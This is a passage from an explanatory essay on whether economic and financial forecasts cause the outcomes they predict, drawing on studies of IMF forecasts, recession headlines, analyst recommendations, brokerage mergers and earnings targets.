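Overestimating average growth by one percentage point over three years raised the probability of a recession in the third year by about 17 percentage points, or 14 with further controls. A recession here means any year in which output per person fell, which happened in about a quarter of cases. Beaudry and Willems then added the team's error in forecasting the first year as a second instrument, which lowered the estimate to between 7 and 10 points. That instrument is less convincing because the error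 depends partly on how the economy was doing. According to *The downside of great expectations* (2022), a summary by the American Economic Association, the published study found that one point of over-optimism lowers growth three years later by about one point.

Replacing one chief with another has a much smaller effect. A chief who had overestimated growth elsewhere by one more percentage point overestimated it in the new country by only about 0.1 points more. That implies a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the probability of a recession (0.1 × 17).

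Debt probably explains the later slowdown. After the IMF raised its growth forecasts, public debt and private credit grew faster, while investment fell relative to output. Growth was higher for about two years and lower from the fourth year on. This part of the study doesn't use the instrument, so the early boost may only reflect good times that the IMF correctly expected. However, Beaudry and Willems cite several other studies, some using different methods, in which false optimism boosted the economy in the short run. If both results hold, an optimistic forecast can be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later.

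Beaudry and Willems think a mission chief's personality is unlikely to affect an economy except through the forecast. But mission chiefs also advise governments, and an optimist might recommend looser budgets. Beaudry and Willems found no significant effect in advanced economies, where governments have many other forecasts to choose from. This is what we would expect if the forecasts caused the effect elsewhere, but also if the IMF's advice caused it and rich countries pay less attention to that advice.

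A chief could also look optimistic because of bad luck. If a regional slump hit several of the chief's countries at once, the forecasts for those countries would all turn out too high, and recessions would follow regardless of what the chief believed. The estimate stayed large after adding further controls, including growth in each country's trading partners, which should capture part of any regional slump.

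### Barely a recession

In most countries, journalists announce a recession when output has shrunk for two quarters in a row. If output shrank in one quarter, a first estimate of −0.01% for the next produces headlines about a recession, but an estimate of 0.00% does not. Eggers, Ellison and Lee (2020), in *The Economic Impact of Recession Announcements*, used this cut-off in a regression discontinuity design covering dozens of countries.

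They found that consumer confidence dropped when a country fell just below the line. In the quarter of the announcement, consumption growth was up to 1 percentage point lower, and GDP growth was also lower, even in the final revised figures. The headlines contained no information beyond the published growth rates, so the researchers conclude that many consumers don't follow those rates. People may also have spent less because they expected everyone else to, as in the laboratory bank runs, but Eggers and colleagues think this is less likely.

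Some of these announcements were mistaken. In April 2012, newspapers reported that Britain had fallen back into recession, but revised figures in June 2013 showed that it hadn't. Such mistakes help the study because, when growth is near zero, a small random error decides whether the recession headline appears. The problems that Cotton and colleagues identified matter less here. News and seasonal adjustment may link errors to later growth, but there is no reason for that link to change abruptly at zero.

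The design would fail if governments adjusted growth estimates from just below zero to just above it to avoid bad headlines. It also relies on few cases. Germany had only 16 quarters between 1991 and 2019 in which output had shrunk two quarters earlier and the first estimate for the last quarter was within half a percentage point of zero.

The largest estimate is also hard to take at face value. In the United States, the first growth figure appears about a month after the quarter ends, so households have only two months of the next quarter left to react. To lower consumption for that whole quarter by 1%, they would have to cut their spending in those two months by about 1.5% in response to the announcement alone.

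### Forecasters who expect a reaction

Beaudry and Willems counted 1,094 recessions between 1990 and 2016, of which the IMF had forecast only 258 a year ahead. Recessions are hard to predict, but the IMF may also be reluctant to alarm people. Forecasters who expect people to react may adjust their forecasts, and their errors are then no longer random.

The current version of Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's paper shows that, in their model, even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy shifts the forecast away from the average outcome and towards the policymaker's target. Suppose inflation will be 7% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank infers the 7% from the forecast, and is equally likely to close 10% or 90% of the gap between 7% and its target. Inflation will then be either 6.5% or 2.5%, an average of 4.5%, but the forecaster publishes 3.5%.

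A higher forecast would make the bank think underlying inflation was worse than 7%. If the forecaster published about 3.9%, the bank would react more strongly, and inflation would be about 6.4% or 1.4%. That forecast would be right on average but would always miss by 2.5 points, for an average squared error of 6.25. The forecast of 3.5% misses by 3 points or 1 point, for an average squared error of 5.

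In this model, forecasts are too low when underlying inflation is above the target and too high when it is below. Anyone who treated these errors as random would wrongly conclude that the low forecasts caused the high inflation, when the forecaster had already expected it.

The changing relationship between the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts and actual inflation makes this plausible. Around 1990, the forecasts rose and fell roughly one for one with inflation. In the decade to the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation, and by the 2010s there was no clear relationship. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model can produce all three patterns, depending on how strongly and how predictably policymakers react.

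Other forecasters may want a particular reaction. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) studied forecasts of the British economy around the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Banks stood to lose if voters chose Leave, so they had a reason to make leaving look costly. They also ran little risk of being found out, because most people expected Remain to win, and nobody could then have checked a forecast of what Leave would do.

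The researchers used a monthly survey of 44 forecasters to compare financial institutions with the rest. Before the vote, when forecasts assumed that Remain would win, the two groups forecast about the same growth for 2017. In the first survey after the vote, the financial institutions' forecasts were 0.73 percentage points lower than the others'. The gap roughly halved over the following months.

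The main weakness is that the survey didn't collect individual forecasts for Leave before the vote, so Bizzotto and colleagues used those made just after it. A separate survey did ask for forecasts for Leave before the vote, and the average was the same in June and July. But the banks in the sample lost about 16% of their stock market value in the two days after the referendum, so their gloom may have been sincere. Bizzotto and colleagues reply that the financial institutions newspapers mentioned most often were gloomier than the others by a further 0.4 points, as one would expect if they were trying to sway voters. They also found no similar gap after the terrorist attacks of 2001 or at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. Still, the banks mentioned most often may also have had the most to lose from Leave, which could explain their gloomier forecasts.

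The average forecast in July 2016 was for growth of about 0.5% in 2017, but the economy grew by about 1.8%. The forecast may have been self-defeating, because its warning led policymakers to prevent the slump. But if banks had published lower forecasts than they believed, part of the gap would have appeared even if nobody had acted on the warning.

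## Do share prices move because an analyst changed a recommendation?

A share price can respond to a forecast within minutes, while an economy takes months, so other events have less time to move the price.

Much of this research is about analysts at brokerage firms. An analyst follows several companies and rates their shares, often on a five-point scale from "strong buy" to "sell". The rating is in effect a forecast of how well the shares will do. Researchers usually study upgrades and downgrades rather than ratings, because investors have had time to react to a rating that has stood for months.

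### Abnormal returns

Suppose an analyst upgrades a share and it rises 3.4% on a day when the whole market also goes up. An event study estimates how much of the rise was abnormal.

The researcher first works out how the share normally moves, using an earlier period called the *estimation window*. Liang, Ramchander and Sharma (1995), in *The Performance of Stocks*, for example, used 250 trading days that ended about six months before each recommendation. Fitting a straight line to the daily returns in this window gives the *market model*:

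normal return = α + βRₘ

Here Rₘ is the market's return on a given day, β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the return the share tends to earn when the market is flat. The abnormal return (AR) is the rest of the share's actual return, R:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

If α is 0, β is 1.2 and the market rose 0.5%, the share's normal return for the day was 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%. Its abnormal return was therefore 3.4% − 0.6% = 2.8%.

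Investors may take more than a day to react, so researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days. The sum is called the *cumulative abnormal return*. If the share slips 0.1% the next day while the market falls 0.5%, its normal return is −0.6% and its abnormal return is +0.5%. Adding that to the first day's 2.8% gives a two-day total of 3.3%.

The last step is a significance test, because shares have abnormal returns every day for many reasons. If this share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, its two-day totals have a standard deviation of √2 × 2%, or about 2.8%. At the usual 5% level, a move is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2.8%, or about 5.5%, so a rise of 3.3% could easily be chance. But if 100 upgraded shares rise by an average of 3.3%, and their other movements are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is 0.28%, which puts the average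 rise nearly 12 standard deviations from zero.

Averaging works because good and bad news about different companies tends to cancel out. *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?* (Loh and Stulz, 2010) points out that averaging fails if the news is related to the event. Analysts often upgrade a share because the company has just reported something good, so averaging 100 such upgrades doesn't cancel out the effect of the good news.

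### Large averages, few visible moves

*Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?* (Womack, 1996) studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerage firms. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out, even though few coincided with public news. After that first move, shares with a new buy recommendation soon gained another 2.4% on average, and those with a new sell recommendation lost another 9.1% over six months. These later moves suggest that analysts had noticed something investors were slow to accept, although brokers urging clients to sell during those months could have produced the same pattern.

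Loh and Stulz asked how often a single recommendation moves a price enough for investors to notice. They began with 154,134 recommendations from 1994 to 2006 and compared each share's two-day return with that of similar companies. They then removed recommendations that came out close to company news. The table shows how this changed the average result for one-step downgrades, such as from "buy" to "hold".

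| Recommendations removed | Average two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|
| None | −3.55% |
| Those within a day of a quarterly earnings announcement | −2.98% |
| Also those within a day of the company's own earnings guidance | −1.91% |
| Also those on days when several analysts issued recommendations | −1.56% |

More than half of the average fall disappears when those days are removed. Removing them could also exclude some real influence, since an analyst who explains a confusing earnings report may move the price too. But the remaining days may still include other news, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer.

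Among the remaining upgrades and downgrades, Loh and Stulz counted a change as influential if the price moved in the direction of the recommendation by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns over the previous three months. Only 11.7% of the changes met this test. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, so some recommendations seem to move prices visibly. About a quarter of analysts never issued an influential one.

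The other 88% may still have had an effect. The 3.3% rise in the example would fail the test even if the upgrade had caused all of it.

Recommendations were more likely to pass if they came from an analyst whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked among the best, or if they concerned a small company. Factors other than the analyst's reasoning also matter. On November 1, 2007, Meredith Whitney of CIBC World Markets downgraded Citigroup, and its shares fell 6.9%. Other analysts had published similar reports downgrading the bank in the preceding weeks.

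### Did the news come first?

Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009), in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions*, found that analysts typically downgrade a share after bad news and upgrade it after good news. Daily returns can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the revision. If a company issues a profit warning at 10 a.m. and an analyst downgrades it at 1 p.m., the day's return includes the reaction to both.

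Altınkılıç and Hansen therefore looked at returns over the half-hour around the time a database recorded each change. On average, prices rose only 0.03% around upgrades and fell 0.03% around downgrades. Most of the movement had come earlier. They concluded that recommendation changes usually give investors no new information.

In *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012) reply that the recorded times of recommendations were often later than the actual ones. Suppose an analyst publishes a downgrade at 9:50 a.m. and the price falls 2% by 10:05, but the database records the downgrade at 12:15 p.m. A researcher who looks at prices between noon and 12:30 finds no reaction. The fall appears to have come before the downgrade, just as it would if the analyst had reacted to news.

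The database, called I/B/E/S, had relied heavily on brokers to send their recommendations in batches, and it recorded when each batch arrived. Bradley and colleagues took 3,993 recommendations from 2002 to 2007 whose recorded times fell within trading hours, and searched for them in newswire archives. They found about 540. The newswire time was earlier for 305 of these, by an average of 2.4 hours. The table shows the average returns for those 305, leaving out a few with missing prices.

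| Change | Return around the database time | Return around the newswire time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | −0.07% | +1.83% |
| Downgrade | −0.09% | −2.10% |

This is good evidence that late timestamps can hide a price reaction, but it may not explain all of Altınkılıç and Hansen's result. The newswires carried only about one in seven of the recommendations, and journalists may have chosen the ones that were already moving prices. Of the recommendations with corrected times, 61% were published while the market was closed. For these, researchers can only compare the previous day's closing price with the next opening price, and the company may have released its own news overnight.

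Bradley and colleagues used an indirect test for the recommendations they couldn't find. On days with one of these upgrades, the share price had risen about 0.8% more than usual overnight, and on days with one of these downgrades it had fallen about 0.8% more than usual. They infer that many of these recommendations came out before the market opened. But the same pattern would appear if company news moved the price overnight and the analyst responded later in the day. Excluding days when companies announced earnings or issued guidance gave a similar result, but that doesn't rule out other news.

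They also looked for *jumps*, price moves far larger than expected from a share's recent volatility. They divided each trading day into 15-minute intervals and counted each night as one more interval. Jumps occurred in 0.44% of all intervals, but in 25% of those with a recommendation, even after the researchers excluded jumps that coincided with more than one type of announcement. The figure for earnings announcements was 16%.

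The comparison with 0.44% exaggerates the difference, because most recommendations came out at night, when jumps are more common. Each share had about 27 jumps a year, and 41% of them happened overnight, so a jump occurred on about 4.4% of nights. Bradley and colleagues controlled for this in a regression and still found that an upgrade multiplied the odds of a jump by about 19.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that recommendations almost never move prices. The size of the effect is less certain, because unrecorded company news could explain part of the overnight moves. A better test would use recommendations whose release dates were unrelated to company news.

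### Lasting and temporary moves

A recommendation could move a price because the analyst has learned something new about the company. The price would then probably have moved anyway once the facts came out, and the recommendation only made it move sooner. A recommendation could also move the price by drawing attention to the share and bringing in buyers who know nothing new.

A recommendation can move a share price by giving investors new information or just by drawing attention to the share. The usual way to tell which happened is to see whether the move lasts. Suppose a recommendation raises a share from $100 to $104. If investors have learned that the share is worth $104, the price should stay there. If the publicity brought in the buyers and the share is still worth $100, better-informed investors can profit by selling to them, and the price should fall back. A price that settles at $102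 suggests that both information and publicity contributed.

### Experts and darts

In October 1988 the Wall Street Journal started a monthly column called "Investment Dartboard". Four investment professionals each picked a share, and four amateurs threw darts at a list of shares. The newspaper compared the results, eventually over six months, and invited the best professionals back.

The column suits an event study because the newspaper's schedule, not company news, determined when the picks came out. The experts may have chosen shares because of recent news, but investors would normally have reacted to that news before publication.

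*The “Dartboard” Column* (Barber and Loeffler, 1993) found that the experts' picks had average abnormal returns of 4% over two days, nearly twice what earlier studies of analysts' recommendations had found. Trading in the shares doubled. Part of the gain disappeared within 25 trading days, and Barber and Loeffler concluded that both uninformed buying and real information had raised the prices.

Liang and colleagues compared 120 expert picks with 120 dart picks from the column's first three years, counting "sell" picks as successes if the price fell.

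| Trading days after publication | Experts' picks, cumulative abnormal return | Dart picks, cumulative abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (day of publication) | +2.87% | −0.34% |
| 0 to 1 | +3.66% | −0.26% |
| 0 to 5 | +2.35% | +0.25% |
| 0 to 21 | +0.89% | +0.76% |
| 0 to 42 | −1.51% | +1.51% |
| 0 to 125 | −9.22% | +0.12% |

None of the returns on the dart picks in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. The dart picks work as a placebo test because they appeared in the same column on the same day as the experts' picks. Being mentioned in the newspaper was therefore not enough to move a price, so investors must have been responding to the experts' endorsement.

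The dart picks are less useful for showing how the experts' shares would have done without the column. *The Wall Street Journal Investment Dartboard* (Allen and Awang-Damit, 1998) reports Barber and Loeffler's finding that the experts favoured companies with lower dividends and faster-growing earnings. Barber and Loeffler saw no reason for these differences to predict abnormal returns.

### How reliable is the reversal?

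The experts' picks gained 3.66% in the first two days, but their cumulative return had fallen to −9.22% after six months. If the publicity caused the initial gain, its fading should have brought the cumulative return back only to about zero.

The market model may explain this. Albert and Smaby (1996), in *Market response to analyst recommendations in the “dartboard” column*, estimated its α and β from a period after publication instead of before it. They found a similar rise on publication day but no significant reversal.

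One possible reason is that experts like shares that have recently done well. A share that has had a good year gets a high α, which raises the return the model predicts for it. If the share then only keeps up with the market, it falls short of that prediction every day, and the shortfall is recorded as a loss. In Liang and colleagues' results, the experts' picks lost about 12.9 percentage points between the second day and the end of the six months, or about 0.10 points a day. An α that was 0.10 points too high would account for that whole decline. Correcting the same error would only raise the estimate for the day of publication from 2.87% to 2.97%. Event studies are therefore much more reliable over a few days than over several months.

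A later estimation window can cause the opposite error. If the price is still falling back during that window, the fall becomes part of the estimate of normal returns, which hides the reversal. Albert and Smaby think the experts' picks probably contained information, but they couldn't rule out a temporary effect from the extra buying.

Faster reversals are harder to explain by an overestimated α. Allen and Awang-Damit studied picks from 1990 and 1991, 37 of them by returning winners and 53 by newcomers. The winners' picks gained about 4.5% in the first two days and then lost 5.7% over the next 19 trading days. The newcomers' picks gained 3.5% and then lost 3.2%. To explain the winners' losses, α would have to be too high by 0.3 percentage points a day, which would require their picks to have beaten the market by about 30% during the 100-day estimation window. That could happen with a small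 group of fast-growing companies, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Greene and Smart (1999), in *Liquidity Provision and Noise Trading*, provide evidence that depends less heavily on α. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay for them, and part of this gap protects them against customers who know more than they do. When experts recommended shares in the column, trading rose sharply but this part of the gap shrank. Dealers apparently didn't think the new buyers were well informed.

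These studies suggest that much of the Dartboard effect came from attention. Other published picks have had lasting effects. *Yes, Virginia, there are Superstar Money Managers* (2025) examines 3,472 shares that prominent investors recommended in the Barron's magazine Roundtable between 1968 and 2019. The shares beat their benchmark by an average of 4.1% over the 30 trading days after the Roundtable met, and the gain did not later reverse. The investors may have known more than the Dartboard experts did. The 30 days also start with the meeting, so the gain may include rises that began before readers saw the picks.

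### From prices to profits

A price reaction shows that investors responded to a recommendation, but not that the company's profits changed. The same is true when share prices fall after someone publishes a scenario about AI.

Suppose an upgrade raises a company's share price by 4%, the price stays up, and profits rise the following year. The analyst may have foreseen the higher profits, but the upgrade may also have helped to cause them, by letting the company sell new shares at a higher price and use the money to expand. The price could follow the same path in both cases, so the reversal test can't distinguish them. Researchers have to look at what the company did, for instance by studying how companies acted after losing an analyst for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

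The head of Citigroup resigned two days after Whitney's downgrade. An event study can estimate how much of the one-day fall of 6.9% in Citigroup's share price was abnormal, but it can't show whether he would have stayed if she had not published her report.

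## What happens to a company when it loses an analyst?

Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few would not show whether analysts change what companies do, because analysts choose which companies to cover. They tend to pick companies they feel optimistic about. They often drop a company when they expect bad results, to avoid publishing a "sell" rating that might annoy its managers. If a company cuts investment after losing an analyst, the bad outlook may have caused both.

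Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, show that when brokerages dropped US companies for ordinary reasons, the companies' next earnings compared unusually badly with the forecasts other analysts had made beforehand. The analysts who stopped covering these companies seem to have known something the others didn't.

### Mergers and closures

A company can also lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its prospects. If two brokerages merge and each has an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged firm usually keeps only one of them. Paine Webber and Kidder Peabody both covered the same 234 companies before they merged in December 1994. They had 101 analysts between them before the merger and 57 afterwards.

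Other brokerages stopped doing research altogether. The Dutch bank ABN Amro closed its loss-making US share business in 2002, and nearly 500 companies lost an analyst. Brokerages had long paid for research out of trading commissions and investment banking fees, and both were shrinking.

Kelly and Ljungqvist repeated their earnings test on 43 such closures and found no sign that the dropped companies later had disappointing earnings. But the test's margin of error is wide enough to include a disappointment as large as the one after ordinary departures. The brokerages' stated reasons for closing are stronger evidence.

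### A worked example

Suppose some companies lose an analyst through mergers in 2005, and a researcher wants to know whether they invest less as a result. The invented figures below show investment as a percentage of total assets.

| Companies | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost an analyst | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| All others | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Matched others | 10.2 | 9.8 | −0.4 |

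When the comparison group is all other companies, the difference-in-differences estimate is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 points. But big brokerages mostly cover big companies, which may have had a bad year. When the comparison group is companies matched on size and other characteristics, the estimate is −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6 points, so half of the apparent effect came from comparing unlike companies.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, sorted companies into thirds by market value, then split each group into thirds by the ratio of book value to market value, again by past returns, and again by number of analysts. This produced 81 groups, and they compared each company that had lost an analyst with others in its group.

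Companies matched on one year's figures may still have been following different trends. To check, the researcher also calculates the gap between the two groups in earlier years.

| Gap in investment (points) | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Diverging trends | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The estimate is −0.6 in both rows. In the top row, the gap was steady until the companies lost an analyst. In the bottom row, it was already changing by 0.6 points a year, so it would probably have changed by the same amount if the companies had kept the analyst.

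### Forecasts, prices and investment

Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 companies, and compared the year before each merger with the year after. The affected companies lost an average of 1.02 analysts relative to matched companies. The gap between the two groups had been stable in the three years before the mergers.

The remaining forecasts became more optimistic. Before the mergers, the average forecast of annual earnings per share was too high by roughly 2.8% of the share price. Losing one analyst raised this bias by about 0.13 percentage points on average, and by 0.78 points at companies with five or fewer analysts. Forecasts from brokerages that hadn't merged shifted almost as much as the average, so the change wasn't just due to pessimistic analysts leaving. Hong and Kacperczyk think the cause is weaker competition. Companies like flattering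 forecasts, but the more analysts a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to provide one.

The 43 closures that Kelly and Ljungqvist studied took place between early 2000 and early 2008 and affected 2,181 companies. Share prices fell by between 0.45% and 1.12% on the day of the announcement, depending on how the researchers estimated normal returns, and had not recovered a month later. Unlike a downgrade, a closure contains no opinion about any particular company, so the loss of coverage itself probably caused the fall. Investors who had relied on the research were now at a disadvantage to better-informed traders and would pay less for the shares. In the published version of their paper (2012), Kelly and Ljungqvist report that prices fell in three separate natural experiments.

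A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, so fewer projects are worth paying for. Derrien and Kecskés tested this in *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* (2013), using mergers and closures. Compared with similar companies, those that lost an analyst cut investment by 1.9% of total assets and financing by 2.0%. According to Virginia Tech's *Investing* (2013), a summary of the study, the effects were larger for companies that were small, short of money or covered by few analysts.

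This response is surprisingly large, given that a fall of about 1% in the share price makes new shares only slightly more expensive to issue and the average company in Kelly and Ljungqvist's sample still had nine or ten other analysts.

*The effect of asymmetric information on product market outcomes* (Billett, Garfinkel and Yu, 2017) found that companies that lost an analyst also did 4% to 5% worse than matched companies on sales growth relative to their industry. The effect disappeared in a placebo test that moved the date of each merger or closure two years earlier or later.

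### What else leaves with the analyst

These results suggest that analyst coverage helps companies grow, but they don't show that forecasts of growth do, because losing a pessimistic analyst might slow a company's growth just as much as losing an optimistic one.

Besides forecasting, analysts question managers, study the accounts and bring companies to investors' attention. Chen, Harford and Lin (2015) found in *Do analysts matter for governance?* that after a company lost an analyst, its chief executive received more excess pay and its managers were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value. Managers seem to behave worse when fewer analysts are watching them, regardless of what those analysts forecast.

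When a company loses an analyst, the remaining analysts become more optimistic, as Hong and Kacperczyk found. Hedge funds also respond by trading on information that brokerage analysts no longer provide, according to a summary of a study by Yong Chen, Bryan Kelly and Wei Wu from CAIA, an association of investment professionals. The studies of mergers and closures therefore measure the combined effect of all these changes, and the missing forecast may be a small part of it.

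Degeorge and Derrien came closer to isolating the effect of an analyst's opinions. They identified the corporate policies each analyst preferred and found that companies moved away from those policies after losing the analyst. Lost publicity wouldn't explain this, because it should push companies in the same direction whatever the analyst had preferred.

### Losing an optimist or a pessimist

Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, used mergers that changed how optimistic the forecasts for a company were, as well as how many there were. Shore first gave each analyst an optimism score by comparing their forecasts with other analysts' forecasts for the same company and year. If a company's three analysts have scores of +20 cents, 0 and −20 cents of earnings per share, the average forecast after one leaves depends on which one it is.

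| Analyst who leaves | Average score before | Average score after | Change in average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (+20) | 0 | −10 | −10 cents |
| Neutral (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimist (−20) | 0 | +10 | +10 cents |

In every row, the company loses one analyst, along with that analyst's monitoring and publicity. If its later earnings differ depending on *which* analyst left, the number of analysts can't explain the difference. Shore's instrument for the change in the forecast was therefore the difference between the departing analysts' average score and the average for everyone covering the company.

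The data cover 27 brokerage mergers between 1990 and 2020, after which 232 analysts stopped forecasting. Those who left were about as optimistic as colleagues who stayed, so brokerages don't seem to have based dismissals on optimism. As expected, the average forecast fell when optimists left and rose when pessimists left.

Raising the forecast by one standard deviation raised companies' reported earnings by 1.04 standard deviations. The forecasts were self-fulfilling only in companies' accounting, because the change came entirely from accruals, which are entries for income and costs that don't match the cash coming in and going out.

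The instrument is valid only if an analyst's optimism affects earnings solely through the forecast. Optimistic analysts may also criticize companies less harshly, and if so, losing one would also change how the company is monitored. Shore also included forecasts for the company being studied when scoring each analyst's optimism. Beaudry and Willems avoided this in their study of the IMF by scoring each mission chief only on forecasts for other countries.

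Hong and Kacperczyk's results are hard to reconcile with Shore's. After the mergers they studied, forecasts rose by about 0.11% of the share price but actual earnings hardly changed, so the optimistic bias grew. The 95% confidence interval for the change in earnings runs from roughly −0.12% to +0.08%, which just excludes the one-for-one response that would have kept the bias from growing. Perhaps managers don't bother to match such a small rise in forecasts.

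### One natural experiment, dozens of outcomes

Researchers have used brokerage mergers and closures to study many other outcomes. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues) found that companies released more toxic pollution after losing an analyst. *Analyst coverage and the quality of corporate investment decisions* (To, Navone and Wu, 2017) found that coverage made companies more productive. *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* reports that companies treated their employees better after losing an analyst.

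The more outcomes researchers test, the more false findings they can expect. If losing an analyst affected none of 20 unrelated outcomes, there would still be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% level. The chance is the same whether one team runs all 20 tests or 20 teams run one each.

Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, simulated the problem with 293 real measures of companies' finances and shares. They invented natural experiments that affected only 10 of the measures. The usual standard detected all 10 but also produced 14 to 22 false findings, depending on the research design.

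Heath and colleagues recommend raising the threshold for significance as findings from the same natural experiment accumulate. Researchers normally call a result significant if its *t-statistic*, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. The recommended threshold is about 2.5 after five earlier findings and 3.0 after 20. In the simulations, a correction of this kind left at most two false findings on average, but missed between one and three of the 10 real effects.

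They then applied the correction to two widely used natural experiments: a set of US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder, and a trial in which regulators relaxed the rules on short selling (betting that a share will fall).

| Natural experiment | Outcomes tested | Significant by the usual standard | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover laws | 114 | 73 | 28 |
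| Short-selling trial | 434 | 219 | 21 |

The thresholds from Heath and colleagues give a rough idea of which results are safest, though their study did not cover brokerage mergers and closures. Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that mergers reduce coverage has a t-statistic of 5.7, which passes easily. Their main estimates of forecast bias have t-statistics of only about 2. That might be acceptable because their study was one of the first to use the mergers, but the estimates would fail if five other findings had come before. Kelly and Ljungqvist's finding that share prices became more volatile around earnings announcements after a closure would pass even after 20 earlier findings. Shore's result for earnings is significant at the 1% level, so its t-statistic could be as low as about 2.6.

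The correction can't account for tests that researchers ran but never published. It can't show why an outcome changed either, and each new finding makes the cause harder to work out. For example, *Information Spillovers* uses mergers and closures to study why share prices move together, on the assumption that these events have no major effect on companies' real operations. But Derrien and Kecskés found that companies cut investment. Pollution may therefore have risen because nobody was asking about it, or because the companies had less money for cleaner equipment.

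Theory does little to predict how losing an analyst will affect a company, because analysts could plausibly do good or harm. Researchers can conclude that analysts keep managers honest if the company behaves worse, or that they put managers under too much pressure if it behaves better. Billett and colleagues cite one study in which companies became more innovative after losing an analyst, although Derrien and Kecskés found that such companies spent less on research and development. Both findings could be true if the companies spent what was left more wisely, but researchers would also have had a theory to explain a chance result in either direction.

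## Do companies change real decisions to meet analysts' forecasts?

Investors judge a company's profits partly by comparing them with the *consensus*, the average or median of analysts' forecasts of its earnings per share. Managers therefore have a reason to make the forecast come true. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found that top executives at US companies that just met the consensus earned 3.6% more, and were less likely to leave within a year, than those at companies that just missed it.

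Missing a forecast by even one cent can matter. According to *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), investors may assume that most companies can find an extra cent somewhere, so one that can't may be hiding bigger problems.

Suppose a company is heading for earnings of $2.99 a share and analysts expect $3.00. Its managers have several options.

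| Managers' response | Forecast | Reported earnings | Change in the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $3.00 | $2.99 | None |
| Adjust the accounts | $3.00 | $3.00 | None |
| Cut research | $3.00 | $3.00 | Less research |
| Persuade analysts to expect less | $2.99 | $2.99 | None |

Managers can meet a forecast by cutting research or by adjusting the accounts, for example by setting aside less money for customers who won't pay. Either makes the forecast self-fulfilling, but only cutting research changes what the company does. If managers instead persuade analysts to expect less, the lowered forecast comes true without having influenced earnings.

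### What executives admit

Graham and colleagues surveyed about 400 financial executives in 2003. The executives' two most important earnings targets were analysts' consensus forecast and earnings in the same quarter of the previous year. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the company's value. They were more reluctant to adjust the accounts.

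The survey asked executives what they would do, and only about one in ten of those approached took part. Still, executives have little reason to claim falsely that they would harm their own companies. Their answers about accounting are harder to trust. The recent fraud at the energy company Enron had made accounting tricks embarrassing to admit, so the survey may understate how often managers adjust the accounts.

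### More narrow successes than narrow misses

If companies did nothing to meet forecasts, about as many should narrowly miss them as narrowly beat them. In Terry's data for 2003 to 2018, companies were about 1.8 times as likely to land just above the forecast as just below it. Economists call this excess *bunching*.

Shore warns that how researchers select and scale their data can produce a similar pattern, although Terry cites other work that found the bunching robust. Researchers also can't tell from the bunching whether managers raised earnings or lowered the forecast.

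Terry therefore looked at what companies spent. US accounting rules make companies subtract research spending from profits immediately, but let them spread the cost of equipment over several years. So we would expect managers who need a higher profit this year to cut research before equipment.

The results fit this. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. Spending on sales and administration, which companies also subtract from profit immediately, grew 3.5 points less. The difference for equipment and buildings was 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower at companies that just met the forecast, so they probably cut research rather than just relabeling it.

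Companies may also raise prices to meet forecasts. *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2023) found that markups, the gap between prices and costs, grew 0.8% more at companies that just met the forecast.

### Companies choose their side

Terry says these comparisons are not causal evidence, although they resemble regression discontinuity. Companies can cut research to meet the forecast, whereas students in Wisconsin could not push their own risk scores across the cut-off.

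Suppose 100 companies are on course to narrowly miss analysts' forecasts and 100 similar ones are on course to narrowly meet them. Thirty of those heading for a miss cut research spending by 10% and so meet the forecast. Now 130 companies narrowly meet their forecasts, and their research spending is down by an average of 2.3% (30 × 10% / 130). The other 70 narrowly miss and have cut nothing.

Having a target caused a 10% cut at the 30 companies that responded, or an average cut of 1.5% across all 200. The gap of 2.3 points doesn't measure this effect. An ordinary regression discontinuity would treat the gap as the effect of meeting the forecast, but meeting the forecast didn't cause any cuts, because companies made them beforehand.

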